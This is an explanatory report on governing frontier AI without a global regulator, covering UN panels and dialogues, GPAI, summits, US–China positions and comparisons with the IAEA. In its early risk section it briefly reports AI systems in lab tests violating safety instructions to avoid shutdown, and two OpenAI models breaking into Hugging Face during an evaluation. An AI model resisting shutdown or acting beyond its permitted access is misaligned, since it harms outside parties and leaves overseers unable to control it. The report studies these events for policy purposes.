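# Governing frontier AI risk without a global regulator: the UN, the Global Partnership on AI and international research cooperation

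## What frontier AI risk is and what a global regulator would do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and people in nearly every country use them or are affected by how others use them. No international body can license these systems, inspect them or stop a company from building one. Governments instead coordinate, aligning their own policies through talks, shared evidence and common methods. They meet at the United Nations and at summits, commission joint scientific assessments, test models together and collect voluntary pledges. In 2026 the United States and China also opened a direct channel on AI.

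People disagree about whether that is enough. Some want a global regulator, an international body with the power to set binding rules for AI, check compliance and impose consequences. Others doubt that such a body could work or that the leading powers would accept it, and a few worry more about how it might use its power.

The term "frontier AI" entered diplomacy in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. The definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now.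 This makes it hard to draft a law, because a law has to fix what it covers, and a numerical threshold becomes outdated within a year or two.

### Risks that cross borders

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. A model that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence for all UN member states (the UN Scientific Panel), collected figures on how fast this ability has grown. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known vulnerability in real software, the best preview models of 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed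 packets. The Panel wrote much less about biological weapons, noting only that advanced models might help private actors with biological threats. That worry rests more on the size of the possible harm, since an epidemic that starts in one country rarely stays there.

A second worry is loss of control, in which an AI system does things its operators did not want and cannot readily stop. In laboratory tests, the Panel reported, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. In July 2026, a loss of control affected an outside company. OpenAI, despite its resources, lost control of an evaluation of two of its models, which broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported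 that OpenAI acknowledged an "unprecedented cyber incident" and that the head of Hugging Face said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Another risk is failure in infrastructure that many countries share. The Linux kernel runs most of the world's servers, and a frontier model, working from flaws already public, produced reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a Linux machine. AI services also depend on a few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the three largest firms in cloud computing hold more than 60% of the world market, as do the three largest in providing access to large AI models over the internet. If banks and hospitals in thirty countries use the same model, they are all exposed to its faults.

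National law can address much of this risk, but only through guardrails on the systems within its reach. A guardrail is a limit or safeguard on how an AI system is built, released or used, whether a company has promised it or a law requires it. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for attack code and restricting a dangerous model to vetted customers.

After the Hugging Face breach, analysts doing legitimate defensive work ran into the guardrails on commercial AI models and switched to a Chinese model, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. An attacker can make the same switch, which limits the protection that guardrails provide.

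The switch is easiest where a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Suppose country A requires every AI company on its soil to block requests for malicious software, but a developer in country B publishes the weights of a comparable model. Someone in country C downloads them, removes the safeguards with a little further training, and uses the model to attack a hospital in country A, even though every company in A has obeyed the law. Country B cannot undo the release by changing its policy later, because a developer cannot recall a model once copies are in circulation. The UN Scientific Panel rated developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" when they publish their weights and "maximum but currently insufficient" when they keep them private.

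### The four powers of a regulator

People arguing about a global regulator often misunderstand each other because "regulation" covers several different jobs. These can be divided into four powers.

Setting rules means deciding what developers must and must not do, for instance that nobody may release a model above a certain level of capability without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Licensing means that a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a system, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. Inspecting means having the right to enter a data centre, read the logs or test an unreleased model, even without the owner's consent. Punishing a breach could mean fining a developer, revoking its licence or imposing trade sanctions on a state.

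The powers depend on one another. A regulator that sets rules but can't inspect has to trust what developers tell it. That is roughly the situation today, since government experts mostly see only the test results that companies choose to share. If the regulator can inspect but not punish, it can do little more than report violations and embarrass the developer. But a body can be useful with only one or two of the four powers, which is all that most international bodies with any powers have.

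No international AI body has any of them. The UN Scientific Panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to *AI explained* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN first held in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for talks. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the UN can next review them in 2027 or 2028, and that the review could "potentially give it more teeth". In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, a type of treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development but still worth creating institutions that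 could set safeguards and standards, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

Regional and national authorities hold some of these powers. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU, though in 2026 the EU delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. In the United States, home to most frontier developers, an executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A global licensing body would therefore ask American companies for something their own government does not.

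### Three institutions people use as models

Proposals for an international AI body tend to borrow from one of three existing organisations, which do quite different things.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator, explains in *Viewpoint* that it does this through technical measures called safeguards. States declare what material they hold, and inspectors check the declaration by visiting sites, taking samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 such checks in 191 states and kept almost 1,400 cameras running. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board must report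 it to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can also withdraw the agency's own technical help, but anything harsher is up to the Council and its members. The IAEA therefore has the third power in full and very little of the fourth. It does not license reactors, which national authorities do. Whether its methods would suit AI is contested.

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess evidence on climate change. It does no research of its own. Every several years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature and report what it supports, how confidently, and where researchers still disagree. Government delegates must then agree on the wording of the summary for policymakers, line by line. This is slow, and critics say it makes the prose cautious,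 but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dismiss the science afterwards. The IPCC has none of the four powers. Countries settle what they will do about their emissions in separate treaty talks.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does joint research. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none could afford the machines alone, and about two dozen now pay for it, roughly in proportion to their national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. People who want a "CERN for AI" usually mean a shared laboratory with enough computing power to study or build frontier systems in the open. The UN Scientific Panel lent that idea some support by observing that developing AI may now take coalitions of countries pooling money, data and talent. But CERN has no authority over other laboratories,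 and a public AI laboratory would not by itself restrain private ones.

### Binding and non-binding commitments

A binding commitment creates a duty under international law once a state accepts it. Usually the state signs a treaty and then ratifies it through its own procedures, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that never ratifies has no duty under the treaty. A non-binding commitment is a political promise, and a government that breaks it may damage its reputation but doesn't break any law.

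*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK, lists concerns about AI from privacy to safety. The governments at the summit, including the United States and China, wrote that they "affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them". That sentence sets no deadline and includes nothing that could be inspected. But the two rivals endorsed the declaration within a two-day meeting, and they would not have agreed on a treaty that quickly.

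A binding agreement can go unenforced. Iran has a binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In a resolution, the IAEA (2026) regretted that Iran had failed for 12 months to remedy its non-compliance, including by withholding information and access that inspectors needed. On September 9, 2026, the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of the country in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors still had no access to key sites. The agreement gave them a legal standard and a procedure for declaring a breach, which are both worth having, but it could not force Iran to let them in.

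Treaties bind states, but private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. A treaty on frontier AI would bind a developer only after its government had made the treaty domestic law and was willing to apply it.

### Where the technology sits

Few governments would need to cooperate, because frontier AI depends on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, and most of it is in two countries. According to the UN Scientific Panel, 75% of the combined computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company holding 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading chips, and the American firm Nvidia for designing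 AI chips.

These percentages cover only known machines and are based on where a machine is located, which is not always where its users are. Compute is also an imperfect guide to results. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13, so China produced about a third of the models with 15% of the large-scale compute.

A few countries and companies account for nearly all frontier AI development, and both sides of the argument over a global regulator can use this fact. An agreement is easier to imagine because it would need very few parties. But a body that lacked either the United States or China would leave out much of what it was meant to govern. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

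The table below lists the arrangements that governments have built so far. The details for the UN bodies, the AI for Good commission and the Chinese-led organisation come from Tanner and colleagues. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. None of the arrangements has any of the four powers, so the last column lists what each can do instead.

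| Body | Members | Founded | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | 2025 | Publishes assessments of evidence, without policy recommendations |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | 2025; first met in July 2026 | Hosts talks |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent scientists, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations | 2023 | Publishes assessments of evidence |
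| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 44 countries at its 2024 merger with the AI work of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies | 2020 | Runs research projects and advises on policy |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | 2024 | Tests models jointly and compares methods |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 national leaders, UN agency heads and company executives | 2026 | Issues calls for action |
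| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Proposed by China in 2025; agreement signed in July 2026 | Promotes cooperation on AI |
| US–China channel on AI | The two governments | 2026 | Direct talks |

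## Why governments chose coordination over a single regulator

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were both open to a global AI regulator. By September 2024 the UN's own advisers had decided not to recommend one, and governments were putting their effort into summits, panels and talks.

### The 2023 proposal

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The proposal combined inspection with something close to licensing, but did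 not mention penalties.

They expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily before individual countries put it into practice. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". National governments would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also suggested an agreement to cap how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Stopping development altogether seemed unworkable to them because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

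Three weeks later, on June 12, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. But he noted that only member states could create one, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. He could appoint advisers himself, and he did so that October.

In September 2023, the British government said its upcoming Bletchley summit would build on work already under way at the UN, the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe, the G7 and technical standards bodies. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Britain would not rush to regulate, partly because it believed in innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed an expert panel modelled on the IPCC instead, and the summit's declaration created no regulator.

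### What the UN's advisers decided

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. They served in a personal capacity and included academics, officials and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were asked to consider, among other things, what a new international agency for AI might do and when.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) does not yet recommend a global AI agency. After a year of consultations, the advisory body concluded that nobody had made the case for an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement". It also found little appetite among member states for an expensive new organisation, and it limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Only the first of these reasons bears on whether an agency would be a good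 idea, since the other two concern what governments would accept.

The UN advisory body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* recommended lighter arrangements than a single regulator, chiefly a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate these efforts. Member states later created the panel and the dialogue.

The advisers left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Their possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the release of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the AI of 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify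 that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The advisers admitted that AI is so fast and opaque that, under this plan, states that wait for a threat to appear may respond too late. They proposed continued scientific assessment so that nobody would be surprised. The prospect of uncontainable systems has looked less remote since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, but no government has treated that as crossing a threshold. The advisers never defined "prospect", and they left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process.

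### The American refusal

Governments had thus decided against a single regulator before the United States rejected the idea outright. In March 2024, the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which every member state accepted. Its position changed under the second Trump administration. On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally and govern it worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

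The United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records Kratsios's reasons. He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He saw "the independence and sovereignty of nations" as the way to a good future, and listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he believed hindered progress. The United States offered a programme to export American AI to its allies and trade partners.

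Kratsios repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Taken literally, this covers almost any worldwide arrangement, whereas the September sentence was about international bodies and central control.

On November 19, 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He called it "super intelligence" or SI, the administration's name for AI in general since that September. Reporters seem to have heard his next remark differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on the White House press pool, reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya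 yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gave the phrase as "globalist regulation". The difference matters because only "robust regulation" could include American law. IANS noted that the pool's excerpts did not identify any new action or specific rule to withdraw.

The same day, Trump told NBC that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So rejecting a global body leaves room for a deal between two governments.

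In 2025 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, replied that Kratsios had misunderstood and that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill was right on the facts. Kratsios was rejecting something the UN had not proposed, since the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue have none of a regulator's powers.

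Some member states do want more than coordination. At the same Security Council meeting, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework and independent auditing of AI systems. Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance anchored in the UN and warned that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and attacked the building of "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on technology exports. American officials who worry that a forum for talks will grow into something stronger can point to these speeches.

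Commentators were divided on the speech. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approved of it as a respectful but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* observed that effective global governance was already so far from reality that it would have been hard to push it further away. Axios (2025) noted that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

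### The reasons governments gave

The most common reason given is that nobody knows enough about the risk. Sunak gave it in 2023, the UN's advisers gave a version of it, and Kratsios went further and dismissed the gravest risks altogether. Scientists do disagree. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and asked governments to plan for that even if the probability was small. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke next, was concerned instead that only a handful of companies would be able to afford to build advanced AI. An inspectorate would help with the loss of control Bengio described but do little to let more companies build advanced AI.

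Still, the lack of evidence that sceptics point to is a much better argument against setting detailed rules than against inspection. Inspectors with a right to examine unreleased models would supply some of that evidence.

Governments also argue that treaties move too slowly for AI. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, described AI as a set of technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form", which is plausible given how slow UN negotiations are. But a treaty can allow some of its rules to be updated quickly. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can vote to tighten limits on substances it already covers, and the result binds every party without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in an annex and update them the same way. Nobody has tried this in a field that changes as fast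 as AI, and states might object to being outvoted on such a valuable technology.

Sovereignty is the reason the Trump administration stresses most. It can't be the whole explanation, since 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA and let foreign inspectors examine their nuclear facilities. States give up some control when they get enough in return. The United States also writes AI rules that reach well beyond its borders, so its objection is better understood as an objection to being governed by others. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, it had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

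Countries without frontier developers also invoke sovereignty, but to argue for international rules. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue must address sovereignty, including states' authority over their own data and protection from cyberattacks. For such a government, the threat to sovereignty comes from foreign companies, and international rules might reduce it.

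Britain also wanted to build on existing bodies, since founding an agency would be wasteful if the OECD, the G7 and the UN already did the work between them. The Advisory Body's figures weaken this argument. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that most countries, 118 in all, took part in none of them, while seven countries, all rich democracies, took part in every one. It also counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but found no agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety".

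### Motives that analysts infer

Governments seldom say that they oppose inspections because AI is useful in war, but analysts infer this motive, with some reason. Kratsios told the Security Council that AI would have "revolutionary applications for war and for peace", and an inspector who examines a general-purpose model or the data centre that runs it may learn what the owner's armed forces can do. *Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, treats AI's role in competition between states as a basic obstacle to cooperation. Such rivalry has not always prevented inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases under a 1987 treaty because each wanted to check on the other.

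The United States and China may also prefer coordination because a single regulator would threaten their lead in AI. They hold most of the world's AI computing power, so they would face nearly all of the inspections and give up an advantage that other countries do not have. Countries that expect to stay ahead have little reason to accept this. China may also be conceding less than its support for the UN suggests, since the UN bodies it praises cannot inspect anything, and Ma's speech combined that support with a complaint about export barriers. No one has offered China a regulator with real powers, so it is unknown whether it would accept one.

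Critics also suspected that a regulator would protect the leading companies, because a firm with thousands of employees can afford licences and audits that would bankrupt a start-up. When OpenAI and its rivals asked for rules in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused their leaders of lobbying to shut out competitors who publish their models. Meta was one of those competitors, so LeCun's employer had an interest too. OpenAI's exemption for projects below the threshold answers part of the charge. But its leaders also observed that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more small developers, while one that rose with the frontier would exempt models that were thought dangerous a few years before. A global regulator would have to choose between these problems on everyone's behalf.

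### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Both OpenAI's leaders and Guterres took the IAEA as their model, and much of the argument over a global regulator has been about whether the comparison is sound. Inspectors need something to count, and in the nuclear case it is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium without which nobody can make a bomb. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that somebody might build one, and it can weigh the material a state has declared and check whether any is missing.

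AI has no such ingredient. The nearest equivalent is the specialised chips on which companies train and run frontier models, and OpenAI's leaders hoped that tracking compute and energy use might make their agency workable. The table compares chips and model weights with nuclear material.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if they can find the data centres | No, anyone who has the file can copy it |
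| Who controls the supply? | Mostly states | A few companies | The developer, until it publishes them or a thief takes them |
| Can someone use it from another country? | No | Yes, by renting access | Yes |
| Can inspectors tell peaceful from military use? | Often, from the level of enrichment | Rarely, since the same chip serves both | Rarely, since the same model serves both |

Chips do fairly well in this comparison during training, when a developer needs a great many of them in a few places with a large supply of electricity. They do badly afterwards, because running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it did, and the file can travel anywhere. Renting weakens the method further, since an inspector who counts the chips in a building does not learn who is using them or for what. The American restrictions of November 2026 dealt with this gap. A chip-based regime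 could therefore monitor the training of new frontier models much better than it could control existing ones.

The Advisory Body had other doubts about comparing AI with nuclear weapons. States control much of the material and infrastructure behind nuclear weapons, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across industry and states. Nuclear weapons are also "expensive to build and difficult to hide", and the advisers expected weapons that use AI to be neither.

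The larger difficulty is political. States promised not to make nuclear weapons, and accepted inspectors, in exchange for help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. The advisers thought an AI agreement might need a similar bargain, in which countries pool resources for research and share the benefits. This could well appeal to the 118 countries left out of the existing initiatives, but it offers much less to the United States and China, which already have the technology.

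The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have no such duty and open only the civilian sites they choose. The IAEA therefore offers no precedent for an AI regulator, which would have to begin with the leading powers because that is where frontier AI is. In 1946 the United States proposed a full global regulator for nuclear technology, an international authority that would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA was created eleven years later with far weaker powers.

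The International Atomic Energy Agency's record offers evidence both for and against copying it for AI. North Korea expelled its inspectors, and in 2019 the agency's director-general complained that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. Quartz recalled that complaint when OpenAI proposed a similar agency for AI, and Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute argued that year that the model had already failed. Iran also defied the agency in 2026. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s, though this is partly because of alliances and the cost of a bomb. An AI inspectorate that slowed the spread of dangerous systems might be worth having even if it sometimes failed.

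The advisers also drew a lesson from two bodies that get states to comply without needing inspectors who can enter a building against a government's wishes. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and an airline or country that falls short can lose access to foreign markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. Its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation with banks and investors. Both bodies depend on countries wanting to fly planes abroad and move money, so a version for AI would work only if developers valued access to markets or chips as much as the freedom to ignore the rules.

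### One body or many

Scholars were debating whether to centralise AI governance before ChatGPT was released. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp studied the history of other international regimes to see when a single organisation does better than several. They found that a central body has more political weight and spares governments the cost of attending many forums, which is hardest on small and poor countries. It can also stop states from picking whichever forum suits them.

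Central bodies are slow and can be brittle. In trade, for example, about two dozen countries finished the first round of world tariff talks within a year in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with over 120 countries, ran from 1986 to 1994. There is also a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because stricter rules give some countries a reason to stay out. Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to last for now and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies would organise themselves or prove inadequate.

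The choice between coordination and a single regulator is less stark in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper starts from the jobs that need doing and identifies four possible institutions. A commission would build expert agreement about the risks. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third institution would spread access to the technology, and a fourth would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. Governments have since created two rough equivalents of the commission, the UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report, and made a modest start on joint safety work through the network of AI safety institutes. They have not created the governance organisation, the only one of the four that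 would resemble a regulator.

Roberts and his co-authors thought governments should stop hoping for a single global regulator. They argued that competition between states blocks agreement on substance and that existing international institutions are too dysfunctional to overcome this, so a new one would have the same problems. They preferred to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. This is the most realistic of the three positions, but also the easiest for a government to use as an excuse for doing very little, because linking bodies that cannot inspect anyone does not give them the power to do so.

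The dispute depends largely on whether separate bodies will coordinate on their own, a question Cihon, Maas and Kemp left open. The evidence since 2020 is mixed. GPAI and the OECD ended some duplication by merging their AI work in 2024. In 2026, however, 29 countries signed up to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States rejected global governance of any kind, so the bodies may be dividing into camps. But the 118 countries that belonged to none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives now have a seat in the Global Dialogue.

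## How the UN brings governments to agreement

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the Global Dialogue, then spent most of the next year arguing over its purpose. By then several parts of the UN were already working on AI, each with its own members and methods.

### What the UN had done by 2023

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Global Dialogue, it was the first global ethical framework for AI. The states agreed, among other things, that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour. Governments have to report to UNESCO on what they have done about a recommendation, but they don't have to act on it. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave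 again at the end of 2026.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and sets technical standards, has run meetings called AI for Good since 2017. They began as a showcase for useful applications, and the ITU later added a yearly session on governance. Attendance grew from 1,500 in 2024 to over 9,000 in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*, 2025). The ITU organised the 2025 session with 53 UN entities, and people came from around 170 countries (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, 2025). The session's main product was the co-chairs' statement, which lists ten "pillars" for AI governance. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered the list to the new Global Dialogue as a possible input.

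The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on July 18, 2023, but adopted no resolution. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

By the end of 2023, the UN had produced a set of ethical principles, set up a large annual conference and held a debate. None of these dealt with frontier AI in any detail, and the UN had no forum where all member states could discuss how to govern it.

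### Two resolutions and a compact

On March 21, 2024, the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted an American-led resolution on AI safety and human rights (78/265). In it, states called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the resolution.

On July 1 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, drafted by China, on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power they need to use and develop AI. It also called for a fair and open business environment, which suits China because it is under American chip restrictions. The United States still supported the resolution. Each country gave up little by endorsing the other's resolution, since neither imposed any obligations, but together they set out the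 two priorities that governments have argued over since.

The Global Digital Compact followed on September 22, 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, data and online harms as well as AI. In it, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both proposed by the UN's advisory body. They left nearly everything about how the two would work to a later negotiation.

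Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, then adopted the Pact without a vote. Consensus in the Assembly means only that no state insists on a vote on the text itself. Some states may still dislike the text, and they often say so afterwards.

### How governments negotiated the Dialogue

The Assembly's president usually opens such a negotiation by asking two ambassadors, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, to lead it as co-facilitators. For the Panel and the Dialogue, they came from Spain and Costa Rica. They consulted governments and outside groups, then published a paper listing the elements of a possible text on February 28, 2025, and a first full draft on March 19. Delegations commented on the draft, often through blocs such as the EU or the Group of 77, which speaks for 134 developing countries, and the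 co-facilitators published four revisions between May and July. At the end of such a process, co-facilitators normally set a deadline and treat the text as agreed if no state objects by then.

The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on August 26, 2025. The table shows what happened before adoption to one provision, on what governments would eventually agree about AI. The details come from *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an account by CADE, a project that follows UN digital policy.

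| Text | Date in 2025 | What governments would work towards |
|---|---|---|
| Third revision | June 24 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision | July 17 | A declaration, through intergovernmental negotiations |
| Final resolution | August 26 | "Common understandings", through intergovernmental consultations |

A resolution or declaration is a formal text that diplomats negotiate word by word and that governments can cite against one another for years. The "common understandings" in the final wording have no fixed form and serve only as input to a later review. CADE identified this as the most significant change from the previous draft and reported that the idea of a resolution had been contentious.

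Governments also excluded military AI. The exclusion appeared in the June draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and the final version limited both new bodies to "the non-military domain". Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) pointed out that this raises questions about technology with both civilian and military uses. Frontier models have both, and the Dialogue may discuss only the civilian ones.

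The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Dialogue seven themes, from safe and trustworthy AI to open-source software, and no more than two days a year to discuss them. The Dialogue must meet alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources", so travel money for poorer delegations depends on donations. The four donors the UN listed for the first session were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

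CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* described the outcome as a "minimum common denominator". Because any state can ask for a vote, the most reluctant government has considerable influence over the wording if the others want its support. They can also proceed without it, as in December 2024, when the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A vote allows a stronger text, but it also puts opponents on record, which leaves them little reason to cooperate.

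Governments had weakened the AI resolution to keep everyone in, and the co-facilitators did get the United States to let it pass. The United States was willing to stand alone, since the UN's record shows that at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. But the United States, the most important member, accepted the AI text without accepting the project. Four weeks later, Kratsios spoke against global governance at the Security Council, and the next day the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch.

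### Why the result binds nobody

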